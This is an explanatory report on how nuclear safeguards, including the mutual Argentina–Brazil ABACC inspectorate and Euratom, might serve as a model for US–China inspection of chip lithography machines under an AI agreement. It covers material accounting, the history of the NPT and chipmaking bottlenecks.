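# Mutual nuclear safeguards in ABACC and Euratom as a model for US–China verification of lithography machines

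## What are safeguards, and why might they apply to chipmaking machines?

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that let outsiders detect in time whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them worldwide. ABACC, which Argentina and Brazil run together, applies them in those two countries, and Euratom applies them in the European Union. Both regional bodies draw their inspectors from the countries they inspect.

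That arrangement may be useful outside the nuclear field. Several groups of researchers have proposed that the United States and China agree to limit the development of advanced AI, which depends on large numbers of specialised processors, or AI chips. To trust such an agreement, each government would want to know how many of these chips the other could make. That depends heavily on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Nobody appears to have published a plan for inspecting these machines modelled on ABACC or Euratom, so any case for doing so must be inferred from the nuclear record and from more general proposals for verifying AI agreements.

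### Enrichment and diversion

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, and weapon designers want around 90%. An enrichment plant raises the share by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it through centrifuges, each of which enriches the gas slightly and passes it on to the next. The same plant can make weapon material if its operator feeds reactor-grade product back in or connects the centrifuges in longer chains.

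Enriching reactor fuel to weapon material also takes less work than the percentages suggest, because most of the effort goes into removing most of the other uranium at the start. By the standard formula for that effort, which engineers call separative work, a plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste has done about two thirds of the work towards 90% by the time it reaches 4%. At 60% it has done about 98%. This is why Iran's stockpile causes concern. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in June 2026 that Iran had still not told the IAEA what had become of its uranium, some of it enriched to as much as 60%, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites the year before. The IAEA (2026) put the highly enriched part at 440 kg and had been unable to verify it since June 2025.

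Safeguards deal with the problem by keeping books on the uranium. The operator of a plant measures everything on site and, as Krawec (2026) describes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, submits a list giving the type, quantity, form and location of the material. Inspectors check the list against their own measurements and draw up a balance for the period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

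The result should be zero, within measurement error. The IAEA compares any gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kg of uranium-235. If Iran's 440 kg is all enriched to 60%, it contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits, and analysts compare the state's declarations with the inspectors' findings and with outside information such as press reports and scientific papers. Krawec says this cross-checking makes the whole system work.

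Bookkeeping of this kind can expose a diversion from declared stocks, but not a plant that a state never declared. To find undeclared plants, the IAEA needs wider rights to information and access, which states grant in an agreement called an additional protocol. Even with those rights, reaching a conclusion can take time. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the agency had reached its "broader conclusion", meaning that all of a country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use, for 75 states, and was still evaluating 63 others with the same agreements in force. To support such conclusions, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 sites.

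### The bargain in the NPT

Most countries accept safeguards because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The US Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021) lists five: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those members, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept safeguards. The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, applies these safeguards to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" in a country.

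Before the treaty opened for signature, other governments objected that inspectors would intrude on their nuclear industries and leave those of the weapon states alone (Hibbs, 2013, *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*). President Lyndon Johnson answered in 1967 that the United States was not asking anyone to accept "safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves", and offered to open to inspection all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. All five weapon states later signed voluntary offer agreements, under which they propose civil sites and the IAEA selects some of them. According to Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain made its offer because of the same commercial concern.

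The offers have had little practical effect. By about 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil nuclear sites, had by its own count made over 265 facilities eligible, and the IAEA had selected four of them. For 2022, Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) lists one storage site under safeguards in the United States, and one power reactor and one enrichment plant in China. A weapon state may also withdraw material from safeguards, which a state without nuclear weapons may not do in order to make a bomb.

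Hibbs puts the neglect down mainly to money. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that safeguards on all nuclear material at some 875 locations, in the five weapon states plus India, Pakistan and Israel, would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year. The IAEA was then using 8,200. Checking one more civil plant in a country that already had bombs would also have achieved little. Hibbs adds that inspections would be much more valuable if they covered every civil plant, or if the weapon states agreed to stop producing weapon material and needed someone to verify it. The poor record of voluntary offers comes from states that had made no promise for inspectors to check, so it does not show that inspection in a great power is useless. The Chinese enrichment plant is an exception. The IAEA went there because Russia, which supplied the plant, had required safeguards in the supply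 agreement.

Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the NPT until the 1990s. Their foreign ministers described it as the disarmament of the disarmed, because countries without nuclear weapons took on binding duties and inspections while those with weapons kept them. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) records that both countries considered the treaty discriminatory. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), drawing on declassified American documents, reports that Brazil saw it as an affront to its sovereignty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) finds that the two countries worried less about slow disarmament than that richer states would use nonproliferation as a reason to deny them technology. They had some grounds for this fear, since the United States had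 pressed suppliers in the 1970s and 1980s to restrict nuclear cooperation.

Unfairness was probably not the only reason Brazil objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wrobel's *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone* says Brazil's policy was driven mainly by its wish to master the complete nuclear fuel cycle and keep "the nuclear path" open. A government with those aims would have disliked the treaty even if it had treated all countries equally. Still, the objection cannot have been to inspection itself, since Argentina and Brazil first made a commitment to each other, which *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* treats as the step that made a later comprehensive agreement with the IAEA possible.

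### What lithography machines do

Chips come out of a fabrication plant, or fab, where a silicon wafer moves through hundreds of process steps on dozens of kinds of machine. The lithography machine projects a reduced image of a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines then etch the pattern into the surface or deposit new material on it, and the cycle repeats, layer upon layer. How fine a pattern one exposure can print follows from a simple relation:

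smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k is a factor for the rest of the process that engineers struggle to push much below 0.3. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine must use mirrors in a vacuum, and the standard model's numerical aperture is only 0.33. With k at 0.3, the immersion machine prints lines with a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres, and the EUV machine about 12.

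A fab with only immersion machines can print finer patterns than the machines can produce in one exposure by splitting each pattern across several, but this requires extra steps and leads to alignment errors and defective chips. China has had to use this method. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which cost up to nearly $400 million each and took it 17 years and €6 billion to bring to market. The Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019, at American urging. Immersion machines still reach the country, and Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to get access to them. IAPS expects China to make only 1 to 2% as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies do. Export controls on etching and deposition machines also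 contribute to that gap, but IAPS regards EUV as a major bottleneck.

Lithography machines limit chip output because a fab cannot finish more wafers than it can expose. As an illustration with round numbers, if an EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours a year, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, one machine supports about 52,000 wafers a year. At 60 large chips per wafer, that is about three million AI chips, before subtracting defective ones. Inspectors would therefore have far fewer items to track if they counted machines instead of chips, but missing a single machine could mean missing millions of chips a year.

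Like a uranium enrichment centrifuge, a lithography machine has more than one use, and can print processors for telephones or for AI data centres. Nuclear safeguards mostly account for the uranium that passes through a plant, but an agreement on lithography would have to begin by accounting for the plant's equipment.

### Proposals to monitor chip production

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement under which the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training. Under Article VI, which covers chip production, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of the fabs that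 make AI chips and of key inputs to them. It would also track each new chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. Production would stop wherever monitoring proved impossible.

The MIRI draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, subject to tracking, but selling equipment for making them would require the consensus of the coalition's executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a fab goes on producing, and that a country might join, build up its chip industry under the agreement's protection and then leave. American officials had a similar worry about the NPT. The National Security Archive quotes their warning that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy"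 inside the treaty, withdraw, and quickly build a bomb. To slow down a country that leaves the agreement, the draft also lets the council limit the number of AI chips made each year.

Scher and colleagues leave the details of how inspectors would do this to an annex that has yet to be written. They name EUV machines as an input worth monitoring and cite the IAEA's experience as evidence that inspectors can track many components along a supply chain. They do not mention immersion DUV machines in their notes on the article, which is a serious gap for an agreement with China, whose AI chips depend on those machines. The annex could close this gap by defining chipmaking equipment broadly.

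An earlier survey from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024), explains why chip production is a good place to focus verification. Millions of AI chips are already spread around the world with no central record, but new ones come from fewer than 20 facilities. Scher and Thiergart judge that tracking critical components such as EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production "for years". They would register the important plants, inspect them, monitor them continuously, and keep export controls on equipment so that fewer countries need inspecting. Their estimate holds only as long as nobody finds another way to make the chips, and they are particularly worried that highly capable AI might help someone do so.

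*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds monitoring for the construction of new fabs, on-site checks that a fab keeps to an agreed number of chips or to authorised designs, and the closure of some fabs, which outsiders could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. Krawec comes closest to nuclear accounting with a "Hardware Inventory Report", a confidential, itemised list modelled on the IAEA's. However, it covers the contents of data centres, and Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no body has the power to demand it. None of these works applies such a list to the lithography machines in a fab.

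### The problem of who submits to inspection

Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will on both sides. This is a reasonable way to isolate the technical questions, but it leaves out whether states will accept unequal rules, which was a problem for the NPT. Current controls on chipmaking equipment and the inspections that go with them are one-sided. American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check how a Chinese buyer uses a machine, and IAPS lists this as one of the difficulties of enforcement. China has a privileged status under the NPT, but in advanced chips it is closer to the position Argentina and Brazil were once in, because a rival and its allies decide what technology it may have.

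In its April 2026 report, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs insisted that disarmament verification follow principles of balance and non-discrimination. It also said that asking China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia at this stage was neither fair nor realistic, given how much larger their arsenals are. China would very probably object to unequal terms for fabs as well.

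Evidence about Washington is more indirect. Johnson's promise was worded as reciprocal and excluded military sites, and it is hard to imagine a later president opening American fabs to Chinese inspectors without getting anything in return. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns against democracies being "held back" by monitoring that others ignore, and concludes that an inspection agency of American allies, without China, is more likely. Such an agency could give its members no first-hand information about Chinese production. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and propose that both verify in parallel.

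If neither government will agree to be the only one inspected, the useful precedents are those in which states inspect each other or the same inspection rules cover strong and weak states. Brazil and Argentina, which *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes as rivals, created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. The agency sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. ABACC (2025) told a meeting of NPT members that the framework behind the agency could inspire other nonproliferation and disarmament efforts.

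Under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), inspectors from the European Commission, the EU's executive, check civil nuclear material throughout the EU, even in France, a recognised nuclear-weapon state. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, France has reported that all its facilities holding civil nuclear material are open to Euratom inspection.

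## How did Argentina and Brazil move from secret plants to mutual inspection?

ABACC's inspectors began work in 1991 and 1992, according to the timeline in ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*. Ten years earlier, Argentina and Brazil were both developing uranium enrichment in secret, outside IAEA safeguards. The inspections followed a long series of visits in which engineers, officials and finally presidents toured the other country's plants. A visit proves much less than an inspection, because visitors see only what the host chooses to show them, while inspectors check the host's declaration against their own measurements. Inviting visitors mainly signals the host's intentions.

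Much of the evidence comes from a 2012 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, where retired diplomats and nuclear officials from both countries went through newly declassified documents together. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015) and warn that the witnesses tended to remember a smoother process than the documents show.

### Early visits and foreign proposals

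In 1973 a Brazilian engineer, Julius Wilberg, visited Atucha, Argentina's nuclear power station near Buenos Aires. A delegation from Brazil's War College followed in 1974, a few weeks after India exploded a nuclear device. The station's director, Jorge Cosentino, argued that the two countries could learn from each other, since Argentina had chosen reactors that run on natural uranium and Brazil preferred enriched fuel. He also thought cooperation would counter foreign claims that either country wanted a bomb. The visits could not settle whether those claims were true, because Argentina had never concealed Atucha and the Brazilians could not learn there what Argentina might build later.

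Brazil's foreign minister put similar arguments to President Ernesto Geisel. The archival study *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025) quotes Geisel's handwritten reply that nuclear cooperation would have to wait for "the resolution of pending issues", including Itaipu. Itaipu was a huge dam Brazil was building with Paraguay on the Paraná River, just upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina planned a dam with Paraguay downstream, at Corpus, and feared that Itaipu would leave it short of water.

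Meanwhile, West Germany hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors and the technology to make their fuel. Brazil's refusal to join the NPT made other governments nervous about the sale. In 1974 German negotiators led by Ambassador Werner Ungerer suggested a South American version of Euratom, to be called SUDATOM, with Brazil and Argentina as its first members. They expected regional inspectors to cost less and to make exports of sensitive technology easier to defend. The Brazilians were not convinced. They signed the German deal in 1975 and a year later accepted IAEA safeguards on the plants built under it, which left Brazil free to build other plants without inspection.

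In August 1977 Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, proposed a simpler idea in Buenos Aires and Brasília. Each country would renounce nuclear explosives and let the other monitor its plants, without having to join the NPT. Brazilian officials dismissed this as the initiative of "an individual citizen", and the Carter administration was also sceptical. The Argentine foreign ministry liked it, partly because Canada, an important supplier, had tightened its terms after India's nuclear test. Outsiders had now suggested both a shared inspectorate and having the two countries inspect each other directly. It is still unclear how much Findley influenced Argentina's later proposals, although Mallea and colleagues found that Argentine officials returned to the idea several times.

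### The dams settlement and the 1980 agreement

In 1978 the United States restricted nuclear exports to countries that had not accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Argentina and Brazil responded by stepping up their enrichment work and hiding part of it. Argentina built a pilot plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Brazil started what Brazilians came to call the parallel programme, in which the army, navy and air force each had its own laboratories and budget.

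When Brazil's foreign ministry suggested nuclear talks in August 1979, Argentina replied that the dispute over the river dams had to be settled first, much as Geisel had replied five years earlier. In October the two countries and Paraguay agreed on water levels that allowed both dams to go ahead. Seven months later President João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with General Jorge Videla.

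The agreement provided for information exchanges and led to meetings of technical experts. As Dunlap points out, neither side promised to give up the option of nuclear weapons. Both could also keep some of their work secret, and Argentina hid Pilcaniyeu for three more years. Brazil sent uranium to China for enrichment in the early 1980s, and Argentine officials told the Rio meeting that they had learned of this only much later, if at all. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, who had handled nuclear matters at Brazil's National Security Council, was almost sure that some of it came back enriched to over 90%, though he thought the quantity too small for a bomb.

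In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, which it calls the Malvinas, and by June it had lost the resulting war with Britain. Brazil condemned the invasion but supported Argentina's legal claim and represented its interests in London. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* treats the war as a turning point, after which both armed forces worried more about powers from outside the region than about each other. But in the month the war began, almost two years after the nuclear agreement, Brazilian intelligence reported that it could not tell whether Argentina had the capacity or the will to build a nuclear device.

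### Brazil turns down inspection

The defeat brought down Argentina's military government. In November 1983, shortly before handing power to the elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, it announced that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu. Figueiredo had received advance notice in a letter that a Brazilian newspaper soon obtained. Brazil learned from the letter that the plant existed, but the letter provided no way to check its size or purpose.

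Brazil was able to partly assess Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu without going inside. Castro Neves recalled that a diplomat at the embassy in Buenos Aires examined the local electricity supply and concluded that it could not power the compressors for enrichment on a significant scale. This worked because Pilcaniyeu used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of membranes and uses a lot of electricity. Argentina would have learned much less from the same check on Brazil, which was developing centrifuges that need far less power. Outsiders could probably estimate the size of a chip plant from its power supply too, but not how many lithography machines it contained.

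In May 1984 Roberto Abdenur, an adviser to Brazil's foreign minister, suggested to the Argentines that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. He stressed that he was speaking personally, and Castro Neves later described the approach as a trial balloon. Argentina was willing, but other parts of the Brazilian government were not, and Brazil let the matter drop.

In early 1985 Alfonsín went further, proposing regional safeguards and then a bilateral system. His foreign minister, Dante Caputo, put the bilateral version to his Brazilian counterpart, Olavo Setúbal, in May. It would have been independent of the IAEA and would have let Argentina reassure other countries without joining the NPT. Setúbal answered that the question was sensitive and needed discussion at home. According to a Brazilian official paper from April, the agencies involved had not even agreed on Abdenur's declaration,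 and reciprocal safeguards went well beyond it. Castro Neves said that each organisation with a nuclear programme was happy for safeguards to apply to the others' programmes but not its own.

Brazil's new president, José Sarney, was in a poor position to overrule them. He had become president only because Tancredo Neves, whom Congress had chosen, fell ill before taking office and died. The army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, had backed Sarney's succession, and Sarney depended on his support. In September 1985 a newspaper quoted Leônidas as favouring a Brazilian bomb. His officers also warned Setúbal that in a war with Argentina, Brazil's ammunition would last five hours and the army would have to retreat north to Curitiba. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's nuclear commission, was astonished to hear this in 2012. Argentina had left its border provinces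 without good roads and bridges to slow a Brazilian invasion.

Leônidas may have been exaggerating the threat to get money, because the army had little share in the nuclear programme. Rubens Ricupero, then Sarney's adviser, did not think the general actively opposed closer relations with Argentina, but he was certain that Sarney would have backed down if the general had. Alfonsín faced no comparable obstacle, because Argentina's armed forces had lost a war and their former leaders were on trial.

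In October 1985 Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its planned route to fly over Pilcaniyeu. Alfonsín knew this when he met Sarney at Foz do Iguaçu the next month, but did not raise it. The Argentines wanted the declaration the two presidents signed there to include the words "bilateral safeguards". Brazil refused and offered a joint working group on nuclear matters instead. The declaration therefore committed both countries to peaceful uses of nuclear energy but gave neither a way to check that the other was complying. In 1986 Argentina revived the name SUDATOM for a regional organisation that other Latin American countries could join, but left open whether its inspections would be regular or occasional.

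### The presidents visit the enrichment plants

A harder test came in August 1986, when the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled deep shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region. Brazil told Argentina in an informal note that the shafts were for radioactive waste, and Argentina asked for nothing more. The explanation was doubtful, because Ornstein considered the site unsuitable for permanent waste storage and Castro Neves told the Rio meeting that the air force had wanted a test field. Castro Neves had also seen a proposal from the air force minister to set off an explosion on the eve of the return to civilian rule in March 1985, using the uranium enriched in China. Technicians thought this practically impossible, and Figueiredo dismissed it as madness. Sarney said in 2005 that he had ordered the site closed but the military had not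 obeyed. Brazil kept denying the site's purpose until 1990, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015).

In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney and a Brazilian party of about a hundred around Pilcaniyeu. That September Sarney sent Ricupero to tell Alfonsín privately, before the public announcement, that Brazil had also enriched uranium. Ricupero thought this made further steps easier, because Brazilian officials no longer felt that an agreement would keep Brazil behind Argentina. Sarney returned the invitation in April 1988 by taking Alfonsín to the Aramar centrifuge plant at Iperó, near São Paulo. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission had advised against the visit, expecting demands for more openness to follow. In November the two presidents went to Ezeiza, where Argentina was developing a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

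Ornstein, who took part in the visits, said the hosts showed enough for the guests to understand each plant's size and capacity, but withheld some manufacturing details. The presidents could not follow much of the technical explanation, but the specialists with them could. Trained visitors could therefore recognise the type of technology and judge roughly what the plant might produce, but they could not establish how much uranium it had already processed, how highly the operators had enriched it, or whether another plant existed elsewhere. None of the presidential visits revealed the secret at Cachimbo.

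By analogy, an American or Chinese delegation touring the other country's fab might recognise the lithography machines and count those on the route, but it would learn little about machines in other buildings. The South American visits were still useful because they publicly involved each president in opening plants that his own officials had kept secret, which made it harder for those officials to treat all access as unthinkable.

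### From visits to inspections

The working group set up at Iguaçu met about every four months and became a permanent committee in 1988. ABACC's directors told Dunlap that a technical group also met monthly from the mid-1980s, alternating between the countries, to work out shared rules for accounting and control. Progress was slow, but many of the diplomats and technicians stayed on when the governments changed.

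Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor won the presidential elections of 1989. Collor was the first directly elected Brazilian president since the dictatorship, and owed the army much less than Sarney had. In September 1990 he went to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime to mark the end of the test site. Two months later, again at Foz do Iguaçu, he and Menem approved the Common System, agreed to negotiate with the IAEA and announced an organisation to run the system. The announcement surprised the experts drafting the rules, according to Marco Marzo, later the head of ABACC. They had expected the two national commissions to inspect each other. The governments dropped that arrangement because they feared that any discrepancy would become a dispute between them.

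The agreement signed at Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991 created ABACC and banned nuclear weapons in both countries. It also banned "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which some countries had considered for large excavations, on the ground that "at present" nobody could distinguish such a device from a bomb. Ornstein described the ban on peaceful explosions as an indefinite moratorium that did not change either country's position of principle.

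More importantly for verification, each government now had to declare its nuclear material. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, ABACC could carry out a special inspection with access to additional locations if the declarations and routine inspections proved inadequate. Each country's inspectors could now check the other's declarations against their own measurements, which had not been possible on the presidential tours. The host country could still protect its technological secrets.

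The Quadripartite Agreement, signed that December, brought in the IAEA and took effect on 4 March 1994. It gave the agency the right to apply safeguards to all nuclear activities in both countries and to reach its own conclusions. Marzo recalled that it took about three years to persuade IAEA inspectors that ABACC could do serious technical work. In 1994 both countries also fully joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, after its members agreed to amend it. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Both had already accepted the inspections that the NPT requires, and some Brazilians asked what their country would gain by signing.

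The Guadalajara agreement came 18 years after the first Atucha visit and six years after Alfonsín first proposed bilateral safeguards. Brazil joined the NPT seven years after the agreement.

### Why did it happen?

Historians disagree about how dangerous the rivalry was, and Spektor describes two schools. One holds that each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other, until a weakened Argentina had to come to terms with Brazil. American intelligence took this danger seriously, warning in a September 1982 estimate, quoted in Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015), that a nuclear device in one country would upset security relationships throughout the region. The other school argues that neither country feared the other enough to want a bomb, and that both worried more about foreign restrictions on their programmes.

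University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012), written by the organisers of the Rio meeting, agrees with the second school and concludes that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Former negotiators have an interest in playing down old fears, and the overflights and General Leônidas's remarks show that some suspicion was real. However, the governments' behaviour at the time supports this conclusion. Brazil's nuclear establishment worked harder on enrichment after the Pilcaniyeu announcement, but its government did not respond with a weapons programme, and Argentina let the Cachimbo affair pass. If this is right, mutual inspection developed between governments that already doubted that the other was close to a bomb, so the case would be weak evidence that inspection can stop an arms race already under way.

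The end of the dams dispute probably best explains when cooperation began. Both governments had made a settlement their condition for nuclear talks, and they reached their first agreement within months of it. The settlement cannot explain why they moved to mutual inspection, which took another eleven years.

Military governments signed the agreements of 1979 and 1980, so cooperation did not have to wait for the return to democracy. But neither country accepted inspection under military rule, and the army's power over Brazil's President Sarney probably explains much of the delay after 1985.

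Ricupero gave much of the credit to Alfonsín and Sarney personally. He thought Neves would have kept relations correct but gone little further. Castro Neves reported that Neves, as president-elect, had asked whether Brazil could react if the Argentines did something unacceptable. Alfonsín and Sarney seem to have trusted each other, although they had no common language and rarely corresponded. But Sarney still turned down safeguards. Collor and Menem agreed to them, although Ornstein remembered their relationship as merely formal. Personal trust helped open the plants to visitors, but it does not seem to have been necessary for inspections.

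Argentine and Brazilian scientists trusted each other before their politicians did. The heads of the two nuclear commissions in the 1970s knew each other from the IAEA's board, and Marzo remembered that the experts who wrote the Common System had met on a training course. One of ABACC's directors told Dunlap that confidence spread upwards from engineers to politicians. But these friendships were not enough by themselves, since four attempts at a nuclear agreement failed between 1967 and 1979. They mattered most in 1990, when the presidents wanted a system quickly and scientists who already knew each other could write one.

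American export restrictions drew Argentina and Brazil together by giving them a common grievance, but also led them to build the secret plants that they later had to open. In January 1984 an American diplomat told an Argentine colleague that nuclear relations with the United States would improve substantially if the two countries renounced nuclear explosives and adopted mutual inspection. By 1990 both economies were in crisis, and finance ministries thought the nuclear programmes drained the budget and deterred foreign investors.

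The rewards were modest. Argentina soon signed new cooperation agreements with the United States, France and Canada, but Ornstein said none transferred sensitive technology. Castro Neves said Brazil got no easier access to controlled goods, because suppliers kept adding restrictions. If China wanted relief from controls on chipmaking equipment in return for admitting inspectors, it would be wise to have that written into the agreement.

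## How does ABACC inspect an enrichment plant?

ABACC inspects five uranium enrichment facilities, two in Argentina and three in Brazil. They include Pilcaniyeu and Aramar, which the presidents toured as guests in the 1980s, and a newer plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The inspectors follow the Common System, which ABACC's *Our Work* describes as a set of measures and technical activities to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The same rules apply in both countries and cover all nuclear material in all nuclear activities, so neither government can exempt a plant from inspection.

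### Who the inspectors are

ABACC is a small organisation. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, a commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians sets its guidelines and supervises the work. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians runs the inspections, supported by eleven administrative staff. The two most senior officials, the secretary and the deputy secretary, swap posts every year, so the top job alternates between the countries.

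ABACC's inspectors have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry and are not permanent staff. At the end of 2024 there were 100 of them, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine. Each government nominates its candidates, the commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions. During 2024 it called up 55 inspectors, who spent a total of 543 inspector-days at the plants, or about ten days each.

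Under the 1991 agreement, inspectors visiting the other country's plants answer only to ABACC's secretariat, which chooses them, instructs them and receives their reports. An Argentine who finds a discrepancy at Resende therefore reports it to the secretariat in Rio de Janeiro rather than to the Argentine government. That makes the discrepancy less likely to turn into the kind of dispute that both governments had feared. Still, the inspectors return to their jobs at home and remember what they saw, and each government probably draws some of its confidence from having had its own nationals inside the other's plants.

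ABACC argues that people who work in the industry make more effective inspectors. They know what a normal plant looks like and where an operator might hide something. They also know what another company's technology is worth, which would matter more between American and Chinese chipmakers than it does between two small nuclear industries. The same practice would send a working engineer into a rival's fab and then back to his own.

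### Declaration, design and stocktaking

At an enrichment plant, uranium arrives and leaves in steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when heated. The operator has to know how much uranium is on the site at any time, so the plant is divided into one or more areas with fixed points where the operator measures it. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* calls the areas material balance areas and the points key measurement points. The operator records the weight and enrichment of each cylinder, and the national authority sends the resulting reports to ABACC. In 2024 ABACC processed 579 accounting reports from the two countries, and its inspectors audited the books at nuclear facilities 95 times.

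The operator must also declare how the plant is built. Inspectors compare the declared design with what they find on site, a procedure called design information verification. ABACC made 61 such visits in 2024 across all kinds of facility. At an enrichment plant the pipework is especially important, because changes to it could let the operator make weapon material. Inspectors may have to check the pipework without a full view of the centrifuges. Arms Control Today reported that at Resende in October 2004 the IAEA's inspectors saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not other components.

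About once a year, the operator takes inventory and lists everything on the site. Inspectors then check the list in a physical inventory verification. ABACC carried out 48 of these in 2024. The inspectors count the cylinders, weigh some of them, and hold a radiation detector against the steel to estimate the enrichment of the uranium inside. Across all facilities, they made 1,581 such measurements, which don't disturb the material.

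Inspectors do not need to measure every cylinder if they choose at random. Suppose a plant has 100 cylinders and the operator has falsified ten of them. Inspectors who measure 20 have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. If the operator has falsified only one, the chance falls to 20%. Random checks therefore work well only when cheating requires many false entries. Even one hidden lithography machine would matter, so inspectors would want to check every machine on the list.

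### The material balance

After the stocktaking, inspectors can calculate the material balance, which is opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and closing stock. An imaginary small plant, for example, starts the year with 40 kg of uranium-235. It receives 100 kg more, contained in about 14 tonnes of natural uranium, and ships out 90 kg in its enriched product and waste. The centrifuges do not create or destroy uranium-235, so 50 kg should remain. The inspectors find 49.8 kg, which leaves a balance of 0.2 kg.

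| | Uranium-235 (kg) | Measurement error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40.0 | 0.08 |
| Receipts | 100.0 | 0.20 |
| Shipments | 90.0 | 0.18 |
| Closing stock | 49.8 | 0.10 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The missing 0.2 kg may not be missing at all, because no scale or detector is exact. The example assumes a typical error of 0.2% in each measurement, which is about what the IAEA expects at enrichment plants. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

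√(0.08² + 0.20² + 0.18² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.30 kg

A gap of 0.2 kg is not suspicious, because it is smaller than the calculation's typical error of 0.3 kg. If inspectors raised the alarm only at three times that error, or 0.9 kg, a plant with no missing uranium would trigger a false alarm less than once in 300 balances. The IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium (below 20%) is 75 kg of uranium-235, so inspectors could use this plant's accounts to detect a loss far too small for a bomb.

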